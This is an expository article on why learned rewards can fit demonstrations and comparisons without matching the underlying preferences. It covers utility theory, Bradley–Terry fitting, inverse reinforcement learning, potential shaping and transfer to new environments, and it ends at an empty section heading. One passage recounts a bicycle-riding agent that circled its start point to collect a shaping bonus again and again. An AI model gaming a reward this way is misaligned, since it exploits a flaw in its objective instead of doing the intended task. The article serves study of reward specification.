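# Why a learned reward can match behaviour and scores without matching the preferences behind them

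## Reward learning and what it means for two rewards to agree

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person or an agent wants from evidence such as demonstrations or comparisons. It usually produces a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome, or to each step towards one, with higher numbers for whatever the person wants more. Engineers use it where they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Developers of language models use it to train a reward model, a neural network that scores a system's outputs. They usually train it on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. However, different preferences can produce exactly the same evidence, so an algorithm can fit all the evidence and still return the wrong reward.

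### Three options and a gamble

Ines and Omar are two people who each value three options, A, B and C. Ines values them at 3, 2 and 0, and Omar values them at 3, 1 and 0. Both rank A over B over C, so both would pick A if they could have any of the three. But they differ when the choice is between B for certain and a coin toss that yields A or C. The toss is worth 1.5 on average to each of them. Ines takes B, which is worth 2 to her, and Omar takes the toss, because B is worth only 1 to him.

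Gambles bring out the difference because they measure distances between options. Let p be the chance that the gamble yields A rather than C, and adjust p until the gamble is exactly as good as B. For Ines that happens at p = 2/3, since two thirds of 3 is 2, and for Omar at p = 1/3. This probability is the position of B on a scale that runs from C up to A, and it is all that choices among gambles on these three options can reveal. The ends of the scale stay free. Put C at any number u(C) and A at any higher number u(A), and the point of indifference then forces

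u(B) = u(C) + p · (u(A) − u(C)).

Choosing the two ends amounts to choosing a constant and a positive scale. So two utility functions u and u′ describe the same choices among gambles exactly when u′ = a·u + b for some positive a and some b. Doubling Ines's numbers and adding five gives 11, 9 and 5. The coin toss is then worth 8, and she still takes B at 9. Squaring her numbers gives 9, 4 and 0, which preserves her ranking but makes the toss worth 4.5 and B worth 4, so the squared numbers describe someone who would take the toss.

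John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result in the 1940s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, a person's preferences among gambles amount to maximising the expectation of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
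- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. (This is the p above.)
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which of them the person prefers.

The utility function is then unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. The theorem doesn't determine how one person's units compare with another's. Ines and Omar both have a utility of 3 for A, but Ines might be overjoyed to get it and Omar merely relieved.

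### Demonstrations and comparisons

Reward learning mostly deals with decisions that unfold over many steps. The standard formal setting, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, and for each state and action a probability distribution over the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step from state s through action a to state s′. The return of a whole course of events, or trajectory, adds up these scores and shrinks later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

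G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. When the environment is random, choosing an action means choosing a gamble over trajectories, and the return has the same role as utility did for Ines and Omar.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain a demonstrated policy. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward turns into behaviour. The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also covers two other common models of noisy optimality, in which a better action is more likely but not certain.

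Comparisons are the other main kind of data. In Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and indicated which clip they preferred. To turn such answers into a reward, the method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two options, the probability of preferring x to y is

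P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

The second form shows that only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap in points predicts how often one player beats the other. The score of a clip or trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The algorithm adjusts the reward to make the observed answers as probable as possible. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) calls the model a widely used approximation to human data, and *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies it to annotators' judgements about which of two driving sequences was more ethical.

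If Ines followed this model, she would choose B over C about 88% of the time, and Omar about 73%. The frequency of her mistakes would therefore carry information that her ranking lacks, and with unlimited comparisons an observer could tell her from Omar without offering either of them a gamble. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons with this kind of noise reveal more about the reward than error-free comparisons, which reveal only an order. They add that the advantage depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise. Someone who presses the wrong button one time in ten whatever the options, for example, reveals nothing about the strength of their preferences.

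### Two ways to lose preference structure

The true reward is the reward function assumed to have produced the data, and the learned reward is the one the algorithm infers. Researchers can seldom compare the two directly, so they compare summaries. A summary is anything computed from preferences that keeps only part of the information in them, such as a policy, a choice frequency, an average score or a test accuracy. A marginal is the distribution of one quantity, without information about how it varies with others. For example, if we know only that half of a town prefers tea to coffee and half prefers trains to cars, we cannot tell whether the people who prefer tea are the same people who prefer trains.

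A summary may lose preference structure. This structure includes the strengths of preferences, which is where Ines and Omar differ, and trade-offs between one good and another. It also includes interactions between attributes (a guest may care about a balcony only if the street is quiet), cycles, and which preferences occur together in the same person.

A reward is identified if unlimited data of a given kind fix it uniquely, under stated assumptions. Otherwise, the data narrow it only to an equivalence class, a set of rewards that would all produce the same data. If the data are rankings, Ines's and Omar's rewards belong to the same class, which contains every triple of numbers in descending order. Choices among gambles separate their rewards into different classes, each containing only rescaled and shifted copies of one utility function.

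A learned reward can miss structure in a person's preferences because the data never contained it. Ines could rank A, B and C a million times, and her rankings would still fit Omar's preferences as well as her own. Telling the two apart requires a different question, such as the coin toss.

Information about preferences can also be lost later, when an algorithm reduces the data to a single score per option. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a buyer who compares cars by whatever stands out in each pair: speed for cars A and B, safety for B and C, and beauty for A and C. Suppose she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and chooses the car she prefers two times out of three. If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to an equal number of comparisons for each pair, all three cars receive the same score, because the best fit reproduces how often each option wins overall and each car wins exactly half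 of its comparisons. The fitted model therefore predicts even odds for every pair and loses the cycle in her choices. More comparisons of the same kind would not change this, but a model with a separate probability for each pair would keep the cycle.

No scoring method could have represented the buyer's cyclic preferences, because a utility function can represent an ordering of finitely many options only if the ordering is complete and transitive. Incomplete preferences can be lost before the fitting starts. For example, Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, then left those pairs out of the database.

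Philosophers disagree about whether anything is lost when a cycle is removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the money-pump argument against cyclic preferences: the buyer would trade A for B, B for C, and then pay a little to trade C for A, ending where she began but poorer. John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better" means, so on his view removing the cycle corrects an error. Larry Temkin and others think different features can properly matter in different comparisons. If he is right, the tied scores leave out something the buyer wants.

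Preferences among gambles can defeat a single utility function without any cycle. In a version of Maurice Allais's paradox, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with 66 tickets for $2,400, 33 for $2,500 and one for nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400, with nothing on the remaining tickets in either case. Write out the expected utilities, and the preference for the certain sum requires

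0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0),

while the other preference requires the reverse. No choice of u satisfies both, so an algorithm that returns a utility function must get at least one of these choices wrong.

### When an ambiguity matters

An equivalence class with many members need not do any harm. Someone who only wants to know what to buy Ines can work with Omar's numbers, because both lead to A. Skalse and colleagues turn this observation into a test. Treat the data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns whatever unlimited data would show, for instance a ranking or a policy. Treat the use as another function g, which takes a reward and returns what the user wants to compute from it. The data source is good enough for the use if, for every pair of rewards R₁ and R₂,

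f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

All the rewards that the data cannot distinguish must give the same result in that use. An algorithm that fits unlimited data learns a reward in the equivalence class of the true reward, so when this condition holds, the learned reward gives the same result as the true one.

Rankings pass the test for choosing the best of the three options but fail it for choosing between B and the coin toss, because Ines and Omar rank the options the same way and would choose differently. Choices among gambles pass the test for that second use, but they fail it if the aim is to give B to whichever of the two people would gain more from it, because the units of each person's utility remain arbitrary. Processing a ranking doesn't help, because anything computed from it is at least as ambiguous as the ranking itself.

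How much harm a failed test does depends on the environment. Software that learned Omar's numbers from Ines's ranking would take the coin toss on her behalf, and she would get 1.5 on average instead of 2. If every action led to one option for certain, the same mistake would do her no harm. Skalse and colleagues find a similar pattern in Markov decision processes. As long as the environment stays the same, most of the data sources they study are enough to compute an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons are the notable exception, because they give only an order, which is not enough when outcomes are uncertain.

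A learned reward is therefore faithful or unfaithful only relative to a use. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation from understanding. A company that wants a machine to copy an expert need not care whether the inferred preferences are the expert's own, but someone studying the expert's motives mainly cares about that. Some differences between rewards are harmless for many uses. For example, potential shaping, which adds to the reward a discounted difference in a function of the state, leaves optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Other differences become apparent only when someone uses the learned reward in a new environment.

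The test checks only whether a data source guarantees the right reward. A source that fails may still yield the right reward by luck, or because the algorithm happens to favour rewards of the right form. The result is also a yes or a no, so a tiny discrepancy in g counts the same as a disastrous one. Finally, the test assumes that the data are unlimited and that people behave as the model describes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely either optimal or noisy in exactly the way the model assumes.

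A proof about reward learning depends on such assumptions. Where they hold, it covers every reward, which testing cannot do. A constructed example is much narrower, but one is enough to refute a general claim. The example of Ines and Omar shows that a ranking does not determine choices among gambles, but it does not show how often this matters in practice. Finding that out requires experiments with finite data and the algorithms people actually use. An experimenter can directly measure the error in a learned reward only if they know the true reward, which usually means programming a simulated person. With human subjects, the experimenter can only check the learned reward against further choices. If those choices are also rankings, even a perfect score would not distinguish Ines from Omar.

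## Proofs about demonstrations in one environment

Inverse reinforcement learning works best when the observer knows how the environment works, what the demonstrator would do in every state, and that the demonstrator acts optimally. Even then, many rewards are consistent with the data. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and treated the size of that set as a key issue for every algorithm they proposed.

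### The conditions for an optimal policy

Let V(s) be the expected return from following a policy from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a once and following the policy after that. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, no action has a higher Q than the policy's own. Ng and Russell turned this into a condition on the reward. In the simplest version the reward depends only on the state, so it is a list R with one number per state. Write P for the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and Pₐ for the matrix that results from taking action a everywhere. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γPV, and therefore V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The immediate reward is the same whatever the action, so the policy's action beats or equals action a when PV is at least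 as large as PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Cevher (2020) gives this short proof in the lecture course *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*. The observer knows everything in the condition except R, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities in R.

Suppose Ines can move freely between a hall, a kitchen and a study, and she always goes to the study and stays there. The inequalities then require only that the study's reward be at least as high as the hall's and the kitchen's. A reward of 0 for the hall, 0.9 for the kitchen and 1 for the study satisfies them, and so does 0.9 for the hall, 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the study. A reward of zero in every room also satisfies them, because every policy is then optimal. Requiring her policy to be the only optimal one rules out the zero reward. But as Vaidyanath points out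 in a review of the paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this still admits rewards arbitrarily close to zero, such as a millionth for the study and nothing for the other rooms.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the solutions geometrically, with each inequality confining R to one side of a plane through the zero reward. If some reward makes the policy strictly better than every alternative, then infinitely many do, even ignoring differences of scale. They also prove that in this case an observer who has to estimate the transition probabilities needs on the order of (d²/β²)·log(nk) samples, where n is the number of states, k the number of actions, d the largest number of states that can follow any one action, and β the margin by which the policy is better than the alternatives. However, this guarantees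 only that the learned reward makes the observed policy optimal, so the learned reward may still differ from the true one.

Some policies are never strictly best under a reward of this form. For pacing forever between the kitchen and the study to be optimal for Ines, the two rooms would need equal rewards, but then staying put would be just as good. A reward that also depends on the action avoids this problem because it can be higher when she moves. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy, in every environment, is optimal under some reward, and that a deterministic policy can be the only optimal one. For example, the reward can be 0 for the actions the policy takes and −1 for all others. So if an observer allows such rewards, no demonstration can contradict the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal, however biased the demonstrator is.

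Ng and Russell added two criteria to choose among the solutions. They preferred rewards under which the observed action beats the next best one by a wide margin, and they preferred small rewards, which they considered simpler. Their linear program maximises

(sum over states of the margin over the next best action) − λ·(sum over states of |R(s)|),

subject to the inequalities above and to a cap on the size of each reward. The weight λ sets the price of large rewards.

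For Ines's three rooms, with a cap of 1, we can solve the program by hand. When λ is between 1.5 and 3, the study gets a reward of 1 and the other two rooms get 0. Below 1.5, the other two rooms get −1 each. Above 3, every room gets 0. Vaidyanath describes such a threshold in general and recommends a weight just below it. But no λ below the threshold makes the program rank the kitchen above the hall, even if Ines likes the kitchen almost as much as the study. Her behaviour contains no evidence about which of those two rooms she prefers, and the criteria give them equal rewards because that is simpler. Ng and Russell call these criteria heuristics. The tie would matter if someone locked the study and Ines had to choose between the other two rooms.

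### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied the same ambiguity by starting with the reward and asking which changes to it leave the optimal policy the same. This matters in practice because engineers often add bonuses to guide a learning agent, and a careless bonus can change the task. Klassen (2016), in slides about the paper that share its title, describes an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned the bonus again on each circle.

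The remedy is to take back on the return journey whatever the agent gained on the way out. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as does each later pair. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. If the trajectory ends, the final state must have a potential of zero. The new return is so G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot choose where it starts, so from a given starting state the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that near-optimal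 policies also stay near-optimal.

In one example, an agent can move freely between two states, A and B, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The original reward is 1 for each step that ends in B and 0 for each step that ends in A. The potential is 0 at A and 10 at B.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 10 |
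| B to B | 1 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

The two rewards suggest very different motives. The original fits a person who enjoys being in B. The shaped reward fits a person who enjoys arriving in B, gets nothing out of staying and hates to leave. If we raise A's potential to 10 as well, the reward becomes −1 for each step that ends in A and 0 for each step that ends in B, which fits someone who only wants to stay out of A. Yet the best policy under all three rewards is to go to B and stay there. A mistake also lowers the agent's return by the same amount under all three. An agent in B that leaves and comes straight back gets 9 instead of 10 under the original reward, and −1 instead of 0 under either of the others.

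Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. In one known environment, other changes can preserve them too, so a demonstration there may fit rewards that differ by more than shaping and scaling.

### Optimal and noisy demonstrators

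The rewards that remain possible after unlimited demonstrations in one known environment depend on how the demonstrator chooses actions. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards remain under three behavioural models.

An optimal demonstrator leaves the most open. Suppose that whenever several actions tie for best, the demonstrator takes each of them some of the time, so that the observer can recognise a tie. Then a reward R₂ fits the policy as well as the true reward R₁ if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state with

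E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

and with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Here S′ is the random next state, and Ψ is the value function of the new reward. In other words, we can choose any values we like for the states, set the expected reward of each optimal action so that it attains them, and let every other action fall short by any positive amount. In the two-state example, let both values be zero. Steps into B must then pay 0, but staying in A might cost 0.001 and leaving B might cost a million. The demonstrator never makes either mistake, so the observer cannot tell how bad they are.

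The other two models allow mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q is computed as if all later choices would be optimal and β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator follows a rule of the same form, but it maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so its Q includes the effects of its own later randomness. Skalse and colleagues prove that both policies leave the same ambiguity, because each determines the reward only up to potential shaping and a redistribution of reward over next states.

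As with noisy comparisons, the frequency of a mistake reveals its cost. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator,

log(probability of a / probability of b) = β·(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)).

With the original two-state reward, going to B is worth 10 and going to A is worth 9, so a demonstrator with a β of 1 goes to B about 73% of the time. Raising the reward for each step into B from 1 to 5 increases this to about 99%. An optimal demonstrator would go to B every time under either reward.

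The same frequencies show why potential shaping remains invisible. It lowers Q by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the differences between actions stay the same. To see that little else is left open, write V(s) for the value of the best action in s. The observer can work out from the frequencies how far each action falls short of the best, which is Q(s, a) − V(s). The expected reward is then

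E[R(s, a, S′)] = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) + V(s) − γE[V(S′)].

The observer knows the bracketed part, and the other terms form a potential-shaping term with Φ = −V. So the only uncertainty left about expected rewards comes from one unknown number per state.

This calculation requires the observer to know β. If we double the reward and halve β, the policy stays the same, so an observer who doesn't know β cannot tell a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones.

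Noise also helps when the observer sees only trajectories and not the complete policy. A demonstrator who takes each action at least occasionally will eventually visit every reachable state. An optimal demonstrator who starts in B never leaves it, so the observer never sees what they would do in A. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in unvisited states can then vary almost freely. The main restriction is that they must not make it attractive to leave the visited states.

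### Redistribution over successor states

Potential shaping moves reward between one step of a trajectory and the next. Redistribution over successor states, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves it between different outcomes of the same action. Two rewards are related in this way if

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a.

Suppose Omar buys a raffle ticket that wins half the time. A reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing makes the ticket worth 5 to him. So do rewards of 0 for winning and 10 for losing, or 5 either way. These rewards describe a man who wants the prize, a man who wants to lose, and a man who likes buying raffle tickets. They lead to the same decisions everywhere at these odds, but they could lead to different ones if the odds changed. Rewards for steps that never occur in the environment can take any value without affecting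 his decisions there.

Better demonstrations from the same environment don't remove the ambiguity in the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the exact Q of every action would know the reward only up to redistribution. An engineer can remove the ambiguity by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action, but that assumes an answer, because it forces the reward for buying the raffle ticket to be 5 whether Omar wins or loses.

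### Matching an expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform as well as an expert without resolving any of this. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s). In driving, one feature might record whether the car is in the middle lane and another whether it keeps a safe distance. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights sum to at most 1. Define a policy's feature expectations as the expected discounted total of each feature:

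μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The expected return is then w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return, whatever the weights are. Suppose an expert driver's totals are 6 for the middle lane and 9 for safe distance, out of a possible 10 each, and a learner reaches the same totals. With equal weights, both have a return of 7.5. If the expert instead gives the middle lane a weight of 0.9 and safe distance 0.1, both have a return of 6.3. The learner matches the expert's return either way, without identifying the right weights. If the distance between the two sets of totals is at most ε, the returns differ by at most ε.

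Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reaches such a match by building a collection of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin is no larger than ε. The learner then picks one of the policies at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen to bring the average totals as close as possible to the expert's. These policies may come from quite different weights, so the algorithm need not settle on a single reward. Abbeel and Ng state that it does not necessarily recover the expert's reward.

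Their guarantee also covers finite data. With k features and m demonstrations, it is enough that

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²)·log(2k/δ)

for the learner to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ. For two features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.5 and 95% confidence, that is about 7,000 demonstrations. The expert need not be optimal, but a learner that only matches the averages has no reason to do better than the expert does.

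The guarantee depends on the choice of features. A driver who cares about safe distance only outside the middle lane has a preference that no weighted sum of the two features can express, because the total for each feature leaves out how often the two occur together. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is close to a weighted sum in every state, the learner's loss grows at most in proportion to the largest difference between them. To remove this loss, the engineer would have to know about the interaction beforehand and add it as a third feature.

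### Agents who discount differently

All these results assume that the demonstrator discounts exponentially, so a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. This undermines the earlier proofs. For example, the potentials cancelled along a trajectory only because each step's weight was exactly γ times the one before.

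*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a gym membership to illustrate the problem. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30 and going home 0. A reward t steps away is divided by 1 + kt, with k = 1. Before buying, the agent values the full plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan is better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals.

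So the reward and the discount rule together don't determine what the agent will do. An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind buys the membership and never uses it, while one that does foresee it saves its money. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would need another explanation for the unused membership, perhaps that the agent likes buying memberships. Skalse and Abate build three behavioural models for such agents and prove that, in general, no inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can learn enough about the reward from their behaviour to identify the correct optimal policy.

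### Optimal policies in the same environment

For exponential discounters, most of these worries about ambiguity don't apply if the learned reward is used only to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Potential shaping and redistribution don't change which policies are optimal there. The rewards consistent with an optimal demonstrator's behaviour also share the same optimal policies, provided the observer has seen the whole policy.

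The reply requires a reward from the exact equivalence class. The zero reward satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities, but it makes every policy optimal, so it is useless for planning. Skalse and colleagues' condition requires equality for the optimal actions and no others, so it excludes the zero reward unless every action really is equally good.

The reply also assumes that the planner finds an optimal policy. Reinforcement learning often stops short of one, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the ranking of all policies may be prudent. Take the reward that gives a penalty of 0.001 for staying in A and a million for leaving B. An agent that stays in A forever loses only 0.01 in total under this reward, so a planner that tolerates small losses might accept this policy. Under the original reward, the same agent gets 0 when it could have had 10. A reward learned from a noisy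 demonstrator with a known β avoids this problem, because shaping and redistribution keep the size of every loss the same.

If the demonstrator is optimal and the environment doesn't change, a machine has little need for a learned reward, because it could copy the demonstrator. A learned reward is more useful when the demonstrator is noisy. If someone goes to B 73% of the time, an observer can use the learned reward to compute a policy that goes there every time. But the usual argument for learning a reward, which Abbeel and Ng repeat, is that a reward is a more transferable description of a task than a policy, and that advantage appears only when the environment changes.

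## Proofs about reusing a learned reward in a new environment

Suppose Ines can stay at home, which is worth 0 to her, or take a bus that goes to a lake half the time and to a quarry half the time. She always takes the bus. She might value each destination at 1, or she might value the lake at 5 and the quarry at −3. The bus is worth 1 on average in both cases, so an observer can't tell which is right from her choices at these odds. Then the route changes, and the bus goes to the quarry 90% of the time. If she values each destination at 1, the trip is still worth 1 and she should go. If she values the lake at 5 and the quarry at −3, the trip is worth 0.1 · 5 − 0.9 · 3 = −2.2 and she should stay at home.

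The ambiguity did no harm on the old route, but now the right choice depends on how she feels about the two places. If she hated the quarry, software built on the assumption that she liked both places equally would leave her 2.2 worse off on every trip. The opposite mistake would leave her 1 worse off.

### How wrong the learned reward can be

Moving reward between the lake and the quarry is an example of redistribution over successor states, which leaves the average reward for each action unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the damage it can do once the odds change. Take any true reward R₁, any old and new transition probabilities, and any list of numbers L(s, a). Then some redistribution R₂ of R₁ has the same averages as R₁ in the old environment and satisfies

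E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a)

in the new one, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

The proof needs only two linear equations for each state and action. If x is the reward for the lake and y the reward for the quarry, they are

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.1x + 0.9y = L.

Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, because each sums to 1. The equations are therefore independent and always have a solution. Setting L to −2.2 gives rewards of 5 and −3. Setting it to 100 gives −122.75 and 124.75, which fit Ines's old behaviour perfectly but rate the new bus route above anything she has experienced.

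The theorem covers any data one could compute from the Q-values of actions, including the complete policy of an optimal or noisy demonstrator. For example, it applies when an engineer learns a reward in a simulator whose physics is slightly wrong and then uses that reward on a real robot.

However, a small change in the odds does the same harm only if the rewards are enormous. If the bus went to the quarry 51% of the time, the lake would have to be worth 161 and the quarry −159 for the trip to be worth −2.2. An observer who knows that every destination is worth between −3 and 5 can be sure that this one-percentage-point change moves the average by at most 0.08. The theorem assumes no such bounds. It shows that the data alone cannot guarantee a successful transfer, but it doesn't show that learned rewards usually fail.

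### Rewards for states and actions only

The theorem also requires a reward that can vary with the successor state. As with Omar's raffle ticket, a reward that depends only on the state and the action removes the ambiguity by assumption. If Ines actually values the lake at 5 and the quarry at −3, an observer who makes this assumption will still value the bus at 1 on the new route and send her to the quarry. Skalse and colleagues point out that adding states, such as "on the bus to the quarry", can put any outcome-dependent reward in the restricted form. However, the observer may have no data about those extra states.

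Restricting the reward to states and actions also makes potential shaping unsafe when the environment changes. If the reward can depend on the successor state, shaping adds γΦ(s′) for the state the agent actually reaches, so it adjusts to any new environment. A reward that depends only on the state and action can include only the average of γΦ(s′) under the old transition probabilities, and that average stays in the reward after the probabilities change.

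For example, suppose Omar walks around a building with two rooms, A and B. Each room has a lit corridor that leads to B and a dark one that leads to A. Omar only cares about the light, so a lit corridor is worth 1 to him and a dark one 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of 0 at A and −10 at B gives the following rewards.

| Choice | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lit corridor from A | 1 | −8 |
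| Dark corridor from A | 0 | 0 |
| Lit corridor from B | 1 | 2 |
| Dark corridor from B | 0 | 10 |

Under both rewards, the lit corridor is better by exactly 1 in either room once we count later rewards, so even the frequencies of Omar's mistakes would fit both. Now a builder swaps the corridors, so that the lit ones lead to A and the dark ones lead to B. Omar should still take the lit corridors, which would give him a discounted total of 10 under his own reward. But the shaped reward gives 10 for each walk down the dark corridor from B, which now leads back to B. A planner that uses the shaped reward would have him take the dark corridors forever, for a total of 0 under his own reward.

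### The same person in a second environment

Watching Omar in the altered building would have exposed the mistake, because he would still have preferred the lit corridors. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two data sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other cannot. They add that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities within one environment, which is a reason to collect data in several.

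In Omar's case, two buildings are enough. Suppose he is a noisy demonstrator whose noise level the observer knows, and his reward depends only on the state and the action. Any reward that fits his behaviour in the original building differs from the true one by a shaping term with some potential Φ. Any reward that fits his behaviour in the altered building differs from it by a shaping term with some potential Ψ. For one reward to fit both, the terms must be equal for every choice:

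- Lit corridor from A: 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 0.9Ψ(A) − Ψ(A)
- Dark corridor from A: 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(A) = 0.9Ψ(B) − Ψ(A)
- Lit corridor from B: 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(B) = 0.9Ψ(A) − Ψ(B)

The differences in potential between the rooms are x = Φ(B) − Φ(A) and y = Ψ(B) − Ψ(A). Subtracting the equation for the dark corridor from the one above it gives x = −y. For the lit corridor, subtracting the equation that starts in B from the one that starts in A gives x = y. Both differences are therefore zero, so each potential is the same in both rooms. Only a constant added to every reward remains, and it cannot change Omar's best policy unless he can choose when the episode ends.

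The same calculation works for any number of states. With n states, there are 2n unknown potentials and one equation for each state and action. The two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. Changing the discount factor instead of the corridors can also determine the reward up to a constant. If the building stays the same but Omar's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the same subtractions give 0.9x = 0.5y and x = y, so x and y are again both zero.

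An observer who knows a noisy expert's policy in sufficiently different environments can determine the expert's reward up to a constant, and two environments can be enough. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this general result to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and to Rolland and colleagues (2022).

Rewards that depend on the successor state require more environments. Two sets of odds would reveal how much Ines values the lake and the quarry, because they give two equations in two unknowns. With ten destinations, the observer would need ten sufficiently different sets of odds. None of them would reveal potential shaping, but it would be harmless as long as the discount factor stayed the same.

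An observer who can design the environments doesn't need to rely on the demonstrator's noise. Villin and colleagues report that Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) proved this for an observer who chooses the tasks and sees the expert's complete policy in each one. For example, if the observer sets the chance of A in Ines's gamble so that each answer halves the remaining range, ten error-free choices locate her point of indifference to within a thousandth.

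### Environments that are nearly alike

The builder might only make Omar's corridors unreliable, so that each leads to the wrong room with a small probability ε. A planner using the shaped reward in the table then chooses wrongly only if ε exceeds 1/18. With a potential of −100 at B instead of −10, the threshold would fall to 1/180. So a reward learned in one building can be safe to use in a similar one if the observer can bound the size of the shaping.

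But the error is also hard to detect when the buildings are similar. With unlimited data, any ε above zero still forces x to be zero. With finite data, an error of 0.1 in the estimated difference between the corridors could shift x by about 5.6 if ε is 1%, compared with about 0.06 if the corridors were completely swapped.

According to Villin and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) treat this as a matter of degree. The changes to a reward that leave a noisy expert's behaviour the same form a flat space through zero, such as a line or a plane. The angles between the spaces for two environments measure how much these changes differ from one environment to the other. When the angles are small, a reward learned in one environment transfers well to the other.

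### Choosing which environments to observe

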